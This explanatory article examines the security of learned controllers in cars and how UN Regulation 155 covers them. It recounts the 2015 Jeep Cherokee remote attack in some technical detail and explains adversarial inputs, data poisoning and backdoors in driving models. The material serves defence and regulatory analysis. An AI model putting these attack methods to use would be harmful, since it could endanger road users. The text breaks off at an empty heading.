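# Cybersecurity of learned controllers in safety-critical vehicle functions

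## Remote attacks, learned controllers and two assumptions in the standards

Automotive cybersecurity is the protection of a vehicle's computers, software and networks against deliberate interference. It became a matter of road safety once cars had both a permanent internet connection and electronic control of steering, brakes and engine, because an attacker who gets in through the connection may then reach those controls. To prevent this, regulators and standards bodies rely on manufacturers to list and rate the threats to a vehicle and to test its software against written requirements.

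Engineers developed both practices for software that people write line by line. In a growing number of production cars, however, a trained model, called a learned controller, now determines steering, braking or acceleration, either directly or through conventional control code that acts on its output. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers that an algorithm has adjusted, rather than from rules that someone wrote. A list of threats and a set of requirement tests may therefore not be as effective for a learned controller as they are for ordinary code.

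### From the camera to the steering rack

A car is travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway with lane-keeping on, and has drifted slightly to the left. If the camera behind its windscreen takes thirty images a second, the car travels just under a metre between images. From each image, a driving computer estimates where the lane lines are, plans a path back to the middle of the lane and calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a study for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and Joint Research Centre, calls these three stages perception, planning and control. The driving computer then sends the angle in a message to the power steering computer, and the power steering motor pushes the steering rack.

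The driving computer and the steering computer are both electronic control units (ECUs), of which a modern car has dozens. Many of them exchange messages over the CAN bus, a shared pair of wires that dates from the 1980s. A classic CAN message contains a number that identifies its content, at most eight bytes of data and a checksum to detect transmission errors, but nothing to prove which device sent it. Every ECU on the bus receives every message, and the steering ECU acts on any correctly numbered steering request, regardless of which device sent it. An attacker can compute a valid checksum for a forged message. Some manufacturers now add a cryptographic code to critical messages, and many place a gateway, an ECU that filters traffic, between the driving network and any device with a radio.

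The most important component with a radio is the telematics unit, which connects the car to the manufacturer's back-end server over the mobile-phone network. The server collects data from the fleet, relays commands such as unlocking the doors, and distributes software updates.

A remote attack reaches the vehicle, its servers or its updates over a network, without physical access to the car. An attacker can enter through the telematics unit and get past the gateway to send forged messages on the CAN bus. The steering motor then acts on a forged message, even though the learned controller may be working perfectly. An attack on the back-end server is potentially worse because one server communicates with many cars. The manufacturer's development systems, which include the recorded driving data and the computers that turn those data into a model, are another entry point, and one that matters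 much more for a learned controller than for a conventional one.

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers, judge the defences against CAN injection and false satellite-positioning signals to be relatively mature. They worry more about the model itself, because an error in perception feeds directly into planning and control, often with little or no human oversight in between.

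### Three designs of learned controller

How far such an error travels depends on how much of the chain the manufacturer has handed over to a trained model.

In a modular design with learned perception, the model only describes the scene, for example by outputting the positions of lane lines or boxes around other vehicles. Hand-written code handles planning and control. This code can be as simple as a rule that makes the steering correction proportional to the car's distance from the middle of the lane, with a second term for the angle at which the car is pointing. The model still counts as a learned controller, because if it places a lane line half a metre too far to the left, the code will steer towards the wrong place even though it is working correctly. This was the usual arrangement in 2021, when Dede and colleagues found machine learning mostly in perception and described its use for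 planning and control as still in its infancy. They also cautioned that an overview drawn from published research may not match what is in the cars, because carmakers disclose little, and this is still true.

An end-to-end design replaces the chain with one trained model. The model takes in camera images and outputs either steering and braking commands or a trajectory, which is a series of points for the car to pass through over the next few seconds. Researchers have built such systems since ALVINN in 1988. The model need not produce an intermediate lane position that a tester could compare with the actual road.

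A vision-language-action model (VLA) adds a stage of reasoning in language between the image and the manoeuvre. It builds on models trained on pictures together with text, which gives it some general knowledge of what an ambulance or a police officer's raised hand means. The term is already used loosely. XPENG (2026), a Chinese carmaker, describes its VLA 2.0 as a single model for perception, reasoning and action that goes directly from vision to action without translating into language. By that description, it is closer to a very large end-to-end model than to the textbook VLA.

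Both newer designs are in cars that people can buy. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues give Tesla as the leading example of a camera-based, end-to-end system. Monika reports for the trade outlet Gasgoo, in *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*, that end-to-end designs became the dominant approach in China over the year to March 2026. XPENG went from rule-based software to mass-produced end-to-end models and then to its VLA, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG VLA, Can Also Generate Revenue*.

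The full rollout of the VLA followed on 22 September 2026. XPENG says the new version retains 30 seconds of road data and predicts the movements of surrounding traffic up to six seconds ahead (Gasgoo, *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup with XOS 6.3.0*, 2026). For cars with weaker computers, XPENG made a Lite version by distillation, training a smaller model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. Volkswagen is to be the first outside customer in China, and XPENG plans deliveries in other countries for 2027.

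All of this is supervised driving. XPENG says so of VLA 2.0, and Tesla's system is at Level 2 of the industry's automation scale, where the car steers and brakes while the driver watches and remains responsible. Europe is still deciding on Tesla's system. The Dutch vehicle authority has approved it, under the name Tesla Assisted Driving, and ten other countries have recognised that approval, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which relays a report from the American site Electrek. The *Q&A* (2026) published on 1 December by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, gave 15 December as a possible date for a vote by EU member states.

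### Two places to attack a trained model

Whatever the design, the model calculates its output y = f(x, θ) from the input x, here the camera images, and its weights θ, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. To train the model, a developer typically collects examples that pair an input with the desired output, such as images of a stretch of motorway with the steering that a good driver applied there. An algorithm then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the average error over all the examples. The developer installs the finished weights in the car as a file. An attacker who wants a different y can change x or θ.

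An adversarial input is designed to make a trained model give a wrong output, and the alteration can be so slight that a person would not notice it or would think nothing of it. Dede and colleagues tried this on a system for recognising traffic signs. A pattern resembling a sticker made it classify a "keep right" sign as "priority road", and a faint change to the pixels of another image made it report more than a hundred signs where there were two. Changing the input x leaves the weights as the manufacturer tested and approved them, so an integrity check on the model file will find nothing wrong. Putting a physical sticker on a sign is not a remote attack in the sense used here, because it reaches the model through the camera rather than a network. An intruder who had already broken into the driving computer and altered the images there would be carrying out a remote attack with an adversarial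 input.

Changing θ gives the car a different model from the one its maker intended. The most direct way is to overwrite the weights, for instance through a forged update. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, classes this under "model control" and separates it from "testing data control", where the attacker alters only the inputs of a finished model. In data poisoning, which is less direct, the attacker controls part of the training data, so that the manufacturer's own training process produces a compromised model. A digital signature on the update doesn't protect against this, because the manufacturer unknowingly signs the poisoned model. The bad data may also come from another firm's training set, since carmakers also build on models that other firms have trained.

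A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a car might drive normally past every road sign except one with a particular mark in the corner. The attacker plants the behaviour through θ and triggers it through x. Vassilev and colleagues note that, in the research literature, only backdoor poisoning requires control of both the training data and the later input. They add that the trigger must be rare in ordinary use, or it would degrade the model's normal performance and arouse suspicion. Because the trigger is rare, ordinary testing is unlikely to find it.

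### Three standards for one wrong turn

Three international standards address these risks, each covering a different cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, including their software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, because the function as designed does not perform well enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks on the vehicle's electronics, from the vehicle's design to its scrapping.

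If a car fails to recognise a stop sign, the standard that applies depends on the cause. ISO 26262 applies if a memory cell in the driving computer has failed. ISO 21448 applies if snow hides half of the sign, an example that Dede and colleagues use for the unusual situations that learned systems handle badly. ISO/SAE 21434 applies if somebody has tampered with the training data. Investigators can usually tell such causes apart afterwards in conventional software. This is harder with a learned model, because its weights are a long list of numbers that doesn't readily show whether the training data was poisoned or merely included too few snowy signs.

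### The two assumptions

Behind these standards, and behind the regulations that go with them, are two premises that rarely get a name.

The enumerability assumption is that the relevant assets, threats and harmful behaviours can be listed in advance. The threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) of ISO/SAE 21434 and the list of threats in UN Regulation No. 155 both depend on it. The verifiability assumption is that software can be checked against stated requirements by review, testing or proof. Without it, measures such as structural coverage (the share of a program's code that its tests have run) would be of little use.

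Both assumptions are reasonable for a conventional brake controller. For example, an anti-lock system might receive five numbers, the pedal pressure and the speeds of four wheels, and set the brake pressure at each wheel. In this invented example, the specification requires that above 10 km/h the controller reduce the pressure within 20 milliseconds at any wheel whose slip exceeds 20 percent. Slip is (v − w)/v, where v is the speed of the car and w is the speed of the tyre's surface. If v is 20 metres per second and w is 15, the slip is 25 percent and the controller has to reduce the pressure at that wheel.

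A competent team can list what can go wrong here in an afternoon. An attacker can forge a wheel speed or brake request, block messages or replace the software. The brakes can then act too weakly, too strongly, too late, unevenly or without a request. The team may still overlook something, but the list is limited because the system has so few inputs and outputs.

The rule can be checked just as concretely. A reviewer can find the line of code that compares the slip with 0.2, and a tester can feed in 19 percent and then 21 percent and time the response. With enough effort, a mathematician can prove that the rule holds for every combination of inputs. Reviewers can also trace code back to the requirements, which matters for security because someone looking for planted behaviour can search for blocks of code that match no requirement.

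A learned lane-keeping model has no complete specification. Its developers can state requirements for the result, such as staying between the lines or limiting sideways acceleration, but they cannot write down which arrangements of pixels are a lane line in rain, at dusk or over old markings that a road crew has half removed. They use a trained model because nobody could write that rule, and the training examples stand in for it. The input is also much larger. A colour image of 1,280 by 960 pixels consists of about 3.7 million numbers, compared with five for the brake controller, and any of them could be part of an adversarial input. A threat list can include the entry "adversarial input", but that entry covers more cases than anyone could write out and doesn't identify which of them the model will get wrong.

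The model also has no code whose lines correspond to requirements. The program that runs it is mostly multiplication and addition, and nearly the same lines run whether the picture shows an empty road or a child. A good model differs from a dangerous one in its weights, and no particular weight stands for "stay in the lane". A reviewer therefore has no unexplained block of code to find. XPENG's Lite model is distilled from a larger one and has its own weights, so good test results for the larger model are at most a reason to expect good results from Lite.

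The remaining option is testing by example. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body, finds that driving scenarios can give assurance for common situations, but that rare ones are harder to cover because data on them are scarce. It also warns that manufacturers may fit their systems to a known set of scenarios, and recommends that authorities keep updating the set and randomise it. This is sound advice for guarding against accidents, but it helps less against an attacker, who will search for a situation that the tests missed rather than pick one at random.

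A security proof would settle the matter, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no proofs of the kind some cryptography has, and that most defences are in use because they appear to work. They are writing about general guarantees, so their remark does not rule out a narrower proof of one stated property for one particular network.

The car's design determines how much conventional software is left to check. If only perception is learned, everything from the lane position to the steering motor is still conventional code. The old methods apply to all of it, but they cannot be used to check whether the lane position was right. With an end-to-end model or a VLA, the old methods apply only to whatever conventional code the manufacturer has kept between the model's output and the motor.

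## The 2015 Jeep Cherokee attack

The best-known remote attack on a car involved only conventional software, and both assumptions held fairly well. In July 2015 Wired published Andy Greenberg's account of driving a Jeep Cherokee on a highway while security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek controlled parts of it from ten miles away. They started with the air conditioning, the entertainment system and the windscreen wipers, according to ITS International's *Hackers remotely control jeep* (2015). Then they cut the transmission, and the Jeep slowed to a halt.

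In 2010, five years before the Jeep attack, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego stopped a car's engine and interfered with its brakes by sending messages on its CAN bus. A year later they did it remotely, but they did not publish the make of the car or the details. Miller and Valasek then took control of functions in a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius through a physical connection, and Toyota replied that its concern was attacks from outside the vehicle. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) explains that they attacked the Jeep in response to that objection.

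Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek chose the Jeep Cherokee largely from a desk study they did in 2014, which compared the electronics of many models. They looked at how many entry points each car had, how an attacker could get from those to the safety-critical ECUs, and what those ECUs would do on command. The Cherokee was one of the three models that looked most promising to an attacker, and it was within their budget.

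### From the mobile network to the steering

The attackers first reached the Jeep through its cellular connection on the network of the US carrier Sprint. Neither Sprint nor the car blocked incoming connections from strangers, so the attackers could be anywhere in the United States.

The connection led to the entertainment unit, Fiat Chrysler's Uconnect touchscreen radio. Programs inside the unit sent each other requests through a message service. That service should have been available only within the unit, but it was also open to the network and let an outsider run commands without logging in. At this stage an attacker could read the car's position, turn up the radio or change the picture on the screen, but could not yet control the steering.

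The entertainment unit contained a second chip that connected it to the car's CAN buses. The main processor couldn't send arbitrary messages through this chip, but it could install new software on the chip, which did not check that the software came from the manufacturer. Miller and Valasek modified the chip's software so that it would pass on any message they wanted.

The Jeep had one CAN bus for comfort functions such as doors, seats and climate control, and another for the engine, transmission, brakes and steering. The radio was connected to both, with no further barrier between it and the safety-critical ECUs, and the CAN bus cannot authenticate a sender. Many of the messages carried a checksum, but the researchers worked out its unusual formula by studying the software of the parking-assist ECU. The same formula applied to every message they were interested in that had a one-byte checksum.

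The last step of the attack, turning a message into a movement of the car, was possible because of driver assistance. Automatic parking and lane keeping require the steering ECU to accept commands over the bus, which would be unnecessary in a car that only a human steers.

### Functions, speeds and restrictions

The bus carries normal messages, which ECUs send all the time as the car drives, and diagnostic messages, which come from a mechanic's test equipment. Diagnostic messages can do more, but most ECUs ignore them when the car is moving faster than about 5 to 10 mph (8 to 16 km/h). The table gives the results that Valasek and Miller describe in most detail. They tried only a few functions because they were mainly interested in the remote route into the car.

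| Function | Type of forged message | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Turn signals, door locks, rev counter | Normal | None reported |
| Engine, by shutting off a fuel injector | Diagnostic | Low speed only |
| Brakes, by bleeding them so that they stop working | Diagnostic | Low speed only |
| Steering, through the parking assistant | Normal, after a diagnostic message to silence the real parking assistant | Low speed only |
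| Braking, through collision prevention | Normal | Brake ECU switched collision prevention off instead of braking |

The speed restriction did not make the car safe at higher speeds. Greenberg's Jeep lost drive on a highway, which is dangerous even with working brakes and steering.

The restrictions on steering came from a plausibility check, which tests whether incoming messages are consistent with each other. When an attacker forges a message, the ECU that normally sends it keeps sending the real one. In the Prius, the collision-prevention system would report that no braking was needed while the forged messages commanded it. The brake ECU acted on whichever message arrived more often, so the attackers only had to send theirs faster.

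The Jeep's brake ECU detected the same contradiction as a fault and turned off collision prevention. This kept the attackers from slamming on the brakes but let them disable automatic emergency braking. The parking assistant also went offline when it received conflicting messages, and the steering wheel moved only slightly, if at all, before the shutdown.

To get complete control of the steering, Miller and Valasek had to stop the parking-assist ECU from sending messages that contradicted theirs. They did this with a diagnostic message, which left their steering requests as the only ones on the bus. But the ECU accepted that diagnostic message only at low speed. The plausibility check therefore forced the attackers to use diagnostic messages, which the speed check made useless on a motorway.

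The researchers got around much of this in 2016, in follow-up work on the same Jeep. They disabled the ECU that sent the genuine messages by putting it into a mode meant for installing software, and could then turn the steering wheel at driving speed. They used a laptop plugged into the car, so the attack was not remote. But it showed that the low-speed limit of 2015 depended on their method, and that another attacker with access to the bus might not be bound by it.

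A check for contradictions also depends on the genuine sender transmitting correct messages. If an adversarial input causes a learned lane-keeping model to request the wrong steering, the request comes from the proper ECU with a valid checksum, and there may be no second message to contradict it.

### The patch and the recall

Miller and Valasek told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed message service in October 2014 and about the bridge chip in March 2015. In May they told the company that the service was open to the mobile network as well as to Wi-Fi. The company released a patch on 16 July, five days before the Wired article. On 24 July Sprint blocked the traffic that the attack relied on, so only unpatched cars could still be attacked, and only from close range.

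Fiat Chrysler also filed a safety recall with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. When NHTSA opened an inquiry into the recall, it had no complaints, crashes or injuries on file, only the researchers' demonstration. The company first put the number of vehicles at 1,416,376 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015), and the amended version (2017) lists 1,416,903. The recall covered Chrysler, Dodge and Ram models as well as Jeeps. Miller and Valasek put the number of vulnerable vehicles only in the hundreds of thousands, so the recall was probably wider than the attack they had demonstrated.

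Installing the software in the cars took much longer than writing it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,134,759 vehicles repaired by July 2016, about 80 percent of those recalled, and 1,397,612, or 98.6 percent, a year later.

The patch was easy to check. Before installing it, the researchers scanned the entertainment unit for network ports, the numbered entrances through which programs accept connections, and found eight open. Afterwards, a filter blocked all eight. Each scan took less than three seconds. Valasek and Miller say that they did not study the patch extensively, and closed ports don't prove that the rest of the unit was free of flaws. But the verifiability assumption holds well for the requirement that the unit accept no incoming connections, because anyone with the car and a laptop can test it.

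The enumerability assumption also held, at least in the sense that someone could have listed the weaknesses. An open service on the radio or a chip that accepts unsigned software is an ordinary entry in a threat analysis, and an engineer can fix each at a specific place in the car. Academic researchers had shown in 2011 that an attacker could reach a car's brakes through its wireless connections, and Miller and Valasek had chosen the Cherokee as a target based on its architecture. Fiat Chrysler evidently had not fixed these weaknesses, although it could have. UN Regulation No. 155, which came later, requires manufacturers to identify and address such weaknesses.

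The recall blocked the attack at its first step by changing the radio's software. It left the CAN bus without authentication and did not change the brake and steering ECUs, which are harder to update remotely. The fix therefore would not stop an attack that entered the vehicle another way. Learned controllers have no equivalent of the port scan. After retraining a model, its maker can retest the images that fooled it before, but cannot list the other images that would still fool it.

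### What 413 reported flaws can show

More recent records suggest that the entry point for an attack is increasingly likely to be outside the car. Srijita Basu, Miroslaw Staron and three colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined 413 automotive software vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024, and published the results in Software Quality Journal in September 2026.

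The researchers collected the records from the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws, and checked them against other security sources. They sorted the flaws by the software affected, severity and the stage of development at which each arose. TRT Haber's *Arabanızın en büyük güvenlik zafiyeti beklenmedik bir yerde olabilir* reports that they also applied the earlier study's method to the newer records for the comparison with 2010 to 2019. Otherwise, a change of categories alone could have produced the trend.

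External applications, meaning phone apps, websites and cloud services, made up 36.2 percent of the flaws, or about 150 of them. Software embedded in the vehicle followed with 23.5 percent, according to Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*. The external share had nearly tripled since the earlier period. Many of the flaws were familiar from ordinary websites, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form or web address. *Understanding the Changing Landscape of Automotive Software Vulnerabilities* (Basu and Staron, 2025) had already described a shift from embedded software towards external applications, but the two studies overlap in period and authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

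An attacker could exploit a flaw in a cloud service instead of following the first steps of the Jeep attack. The manufacturer's server already has permission to communicate with the car, so an attacker who controls the server does not need to find an open port on the radio. Whether the attacker can then reach the brakes depends on the barriers between systems inside the vehicle. Basu recommends separating driving systems from entertainment and other connected functions.

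The team also used five scanning tools to check software libraries, the ready-made components that programmers reuse. The tools found 827 vulnerable libraries in 20 open-source projects used in automotive software or its development. Some projects shared the same libraries, so one flaw may affect several manufacturers. However, Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* points out that a vulnerable library in a project does not mean that any particular car contains the vulnerable version, or that an attacker could reach it there.

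The same caution applies to the 413 flaws. About 45 percent were rated high severity and another 16 percent critical, but only 17 automotive flaws from the period appeared in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*. The 17 is a minimum, since attacks can go unnoticed or unreported. The study did not involve taking over any driving function, and it cannot show what proportion of cars is open to attack. The shift towards external applications is also a change in what people report. Websites are easier to test than brake ECUs, because testing an ECU requires at least the part and often the car, and more testing produces more reports.

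Vulnerability databases suit flaws that can be traced to a particular product and version, as the Jeep's were. A learned driving model's tendency to misread certain images is much harder to record in that form, so a low count of such entries would be weak evidence that the problem is rare.

### The manufacturer as the way in

The Jeep attackers had to break into a connection that was meant for other things. Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and Akershus in Norway, investigated a case in which the remote access was intentional. In 2025 it had two electric buses tested inside a mountain, isolated from outside networks. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL.

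Unlike the VDL bus, the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, and its manufacturer had direct access to it for updates and diagnostics. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes a mobile network connection, through a Romanian SIM card, to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concludes that the manufacturer could in theory use this connection to stop the bus or disable it. The cameras had no internet connection, so there was no risk of the bus transmitting pictures.

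Fortune (2025) wrote that the test had shown that Yutong, the manufacturer, could turn the buses off remotely, but Ruter's statement describes a theoretical possibility and does not report that anyone did it. electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports that Yutong denied it could control the buses from China and said that software could not manipulate steering, braking or acceleration. Ruter's finding and Yutong's narrower claim about steering and braking may both be true, because cutting the power can immobilise a bus without any command to its steering or brakes.

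The testers also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and its provider has since fixed them. A patch cannot simply remove the manufacturer's own access, because the bus needs it for updates. Ruter's solution was to control the connection. The bus had few links between its internal systems and only one route from outside to its critical functions, so Ruter could easily cut the bus off, or delay incoming signals and inspect an update before it arrived.

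Ruter's experts compare the functions of today's buses to those of a car from 2016 and expect the risk to grow as buses gain driver assistance and automation. Ruter expects the next generation's systems to be more closely integrated and harder to isolate, so it wants its firewalls in place before those buses arrive.

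## UN Regulation No. 155 and its list of threats

UN Regulation No. 155 (R155), the international regulation on vehicle cybersecurity, has an annex of threats that covers every step of the Jeep attack. The threats include internet ports left open, forged software for vehicle systems, gateways that an intruder can get past to send CAN messages, and malicious diagnostic messages. A manufacturer seeking approval today for the Cherokee's 2015 electronics would have to show what it had done about each of them.

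R155 took effect in January 2021. In the European Union it has applied to new types of car, bus, van and lorry since 6 July 2022 and to existing types since 7 July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide by the British approval authority VCA. Both dates were two years later for vehicles built in small series. *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance* (Oberti, Abrate and colleagues, 2024) names Japan and South Korea as partner markets with the same focus and describes similar mandatory standards in China. For the United States, it reports only non-binding guidance from NHTSA.

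*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the consolidated text in the Official Journal of the European Union, includes all amendments up to 10 January 2025. It does not contain the terms "machine learning", "artificial intelligence" or "training data", but a broadly worded duty can cover a technology without naming it.

### A certificate for the company, an approval for the car

A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cyber security management system before it can get a car approved. This system is the set of processes by which the company finds, rates and reduces the risks of attack. The processes must cover development, production and the years afterwards, until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. The approval authority audits them, and the VCA also interviews the people involved. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner.

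The manufacturer then applies for type approval of the vehicle. It submits a diagram of the electronics, the results of its risk assessment, and descriptions of its protective measures and the tests it has run. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle. If the manufacturer's certificate expires, the authority can withdraw the approvals that depended on it.

Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under R155. A carmaker that buys a trained driving model from another firm is therefore responsible for that model, and R155 requires the carmaker to identify and manage the risks its suppliers introduce.

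R155 defines a vehicle type by the manufacturer's name for it and the essentials of its electronic architecture and external connections, so two cars with the same computers but different weights can belong to the same type. The manufacturer must notify the authority of any modification that affects cybersecurity performance, but much of what happens when it retrains a model falls under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates.

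### From the risk assessment to the test

Paragraph 7.3.3 requires the manufacturer to identify the critical elements of the vehicle and perform an "exhaustive risk assessment". The assessment must cover the individual elements, their interactions and their connections to outside systems. The manufacturer must consider every threat in Part A of Annex 5, "as well as any other relevant risk". An assessment can be exhaustive only if someone can list the risks, so this legal duty depends on the enumerability assumption.

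Paragraph 7.3.4 requires the manufacturer to protect the vehicle against the risks identified in that assessment. Parts B and C of the annex list mitigations, numbered M1 to M24, and the manufacturer must apply the relevant ones. Where a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must apply another appropriate one. This provision matters for learned controllers because few of the listed mitigations fit them.

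Under paragraph 5.1.2, the authority tests a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has implemented the measures it documented. The tests cover a sample of risks, focusing on those the manufacturer rated as high, usually by the method of ISO/SAE 21434. If the manufacturer overlooked a risk, the authority therefore has no documented measure to test, and a risk rated as low is less likely to be in the sample.

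Sampling works well for conventional protections. If a tester sends the car an unsigned update and the car rejects it, the tester can infer a lot from this result about how the car would handle other unsigned updates, because the same few lines of code check every update. If the tester instead shows a lane-keeping model fifty altered road markings and it handles all of them correctly, the result applies to those fifty and, to an unknown degree, to similar ones, so an attacker can still search for a marking that the model handles incorrectly.

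Paragraph 7.2.2.4 of R155 requires the manufacturer to monitor continually for attacks, including on vehicles already sold and registered. The manufacturer must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting the driver's privacy. Under paragraph 7.4.1, it must report the results to the authority at least once a year, including any new attacks, and confirm that its mitigations are still effective. If the report is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate.

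These duties are probably the part of R155 best suited to learned controllers, since they assume that new threats will appear. But the manufacturer must first recognise an attack in the data. A forged update leaves traces such as a failed signature check. When a painted line misleads a lane-keeping model, the log may contain only a normal image, a valid steering request and perhaps a record of the driver suddenly grabbing the wheel, which drivers also do when a model makes an ordinary mistake.

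### Six entries and three attacks

Annex 5 describes Part A as a baseline. Part A has about thirty headings, from attacks on the manufacturer's servers to physical tampering, with more than sixty numbered examples. Six of these examples are the most obvious matches for an attack on a learned lane-keeping controller. The table compares them with three such attacks: overwriting the weights in the car, poisoning the training data, and painting an adversarial marking on the road.

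| Entry in Annex 5 | Altered weights | Poisoned training data | Adversarial road marking | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1 Malicious internal messages, such as CAN | No | No | No | M15: consider measures to detect them |
| 16.3 Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | No | No | Arguably | M20: security controls on systems with remote access |
| 25.1 Falsified configuration parameters of key functions | Yes | No | No | M7: access control |
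| 27.1 Compromised parts or supplies | If a supplier's product contains them | If a supplier's model was trained on it | No | M23: best practice in development |
| 28.1 Software bugs | Only as a way in | Only if a learned behaviour counts as a bug | Only if a learned behaviour counts as a bug | M23, and security testing with adequate coverage |
| 32.1 Physical manipulation, including of sensor information | Only through the hardware | No | Yes, by analogy | M9: prevent and detect unauthorised access |

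Altered weights are the easiest case for R155, which here applies to a learned controller almost as it does to a conventional one. Entry 25.1 covers unauthorized changes to the parameters of key functions, such as brake data and the threshold at which an airbag inflates. A model's weights are also parameters of a key function, and access control protects a file equally well however many parameters it contains. Other entries cover ways an attacker might reach the file, including forged over-the-air updates and overwriting data through a communication channel.

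Entry 11.1 doesn't help, even though the attack produces a harmful CAN message, because the proper ECU sends the wrong steering request and nobody has forged anything on the bus. A detector might still flag an absurd request, such as full lock at motorway speed, but an attacker could choose weights that cause only slight steering errors.

The list covers poisoned training data less clearly. Entry 27.1 covers hardware or software that someone has engineered to enable an attack, which fairly describes a backdoored model bought from a supplier. The entry is harder to apply when the carmaker trains the model itself, because the poisoned images are neither hardware nor software, and the carmaker may have collected them with its own cars.

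If an intruder changes those images on the manufacturer's computers, the entry for unauthorised internet access to back-end servers may apply. But Annex 5 lists that entry under servers "related to vehicles in the field", and a cluster used only for training is arguably not one of them. An attacker can also influence the images without any unauthorised access, by contributing to a public dataset or arranging objects along a road where the carmaker's test cars record.

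The annex's closest description of a poisoned model is entry 12.3, on updates, which covers software that someone manipulated before the update process began, "although the update process is intact". A poisoned model that the manufacturer signs and distributes fits this description. However, the listed mitigation, a secure update procedure (M16), would still deliver that model to every car. For compromised supplies and software bugs, the annex refers to best practice in development (M23) without defining it. A manufacturer could reasonably include checks on training data under that heading, but an authority that wanted to insist on them would find no text in the annex that requires them.

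Entry 32.1 is the closest match for the adversarial road marking. One of its examples is a person holding a magnet near a gearbox's Hall effect sensor, which measures magnetic fields. The sensor is working correctly and the field is real, but someone has put it there to deceive the car. A false line on the asphalt works the same way on a camera.

Part B of the annex doesn't follow this through. For entry 32.1, it mentions only manipulation of the manufacturer's hardware, such as adding unauthorised hardware to the car, and the mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. A lock or tamper seal may help against someone with a magnet, who needs access to the gearbox, but not against someone with paint, who needs access only to a public road.

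Entry 16.3 has a similar problem. "Interference with sensors" could include a misleading marking, but the phrase is listed under external connectivity, next to remote keys and telematics, and the mitigation concerns systems with remote access. A manufacturer could even argue that the marking is outside R155, because the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". This argument is weak because the gearbox example shows that the drafters considered deception of a working sensor, at least when somebody tampers with the car to do it.

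The remaining threat is software bugs. A conventional bug is a specific mistake in the code, and correcting it removes the fault. But a model can misread a marking even if its code has no mistakes. R155 defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit, which is broad enough to include the misreading even if the term "bug" is not. The mitigation is harder to apply, because it calls for security testing with "adequate coverage". Testers can at least count the lines or branches of code that their tests have run, but there is no agreed way to measure the share of possible road scenes that a test has covered.

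### A genuine image of a false line

The annex's main protection against false information is mitigation M10, under which the vehicle verifies the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. Authenticity means that a message comes from its stated sender, and integrity means that nobody has changed it on the way. M10 applies to spoofed positioning signals, injected code, replayed messages, and malicious messages from other vehicles or diagnostic equipment. For malicious messages on the CAN bus, the annex lists only M15, under which the manufacturer "should" consider detecting them.

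Suppose a manufacturer goes beyond the annex and applies M10 to the camera as well. The camera and the driving computer share a secret key k. With each image x, the camera sends a short code t = MAC(k, x), where MAC is a function whose result nobody can feasibly predict without the key. The driving computer recalculates the code from the image it received. If even one pixel has changed on the way, the two codes will almost certainly differ, and the computer will discard the image.

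This would defeat an intruder who altered images between the camera and the driving computer without having the key. It would not defeat a false line painted on the road, because the line is already in the image when the camera calculates the code. The driving computer would correctly find that the image came from the camera and that nobody had changed it.

Annex 5 lists accepting information from an untrusted source among the threats to communication channels. In everyday language, that entry would also describe a car that relies on whatever it detects on the road. Its mitigation is again M10, which requires the vehicle to verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. A car can do this for a digital warning broadcast by a roadworks trailer, because the trailer can sign the warning, but a painted line has no sender or key and so has no signature to check.

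A more useful remark in the annex is that correlating data from different sources could mitigate attacks on sensors. It appears beside the entries on falsified mileage, blocked monitoring and altered diagnostic data. A lane-keeping system might compare the line in the image with a map or with the path of the car ahead, which could catch a false line that leads off the mapped carriageway. A false line that shifts the car by thirty centimetres is harder to catch, especially at roadworks, where the real lines have moved and the map may be out of date.

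Paragraph 7.3.4 allows a manufacturer to use this idea as "another appropriate mitigation". An authority would then have to judge whether the mitigation was sufficient, but R155 does not specify how often the comparison has to succeed.

### Amendments since January 2025

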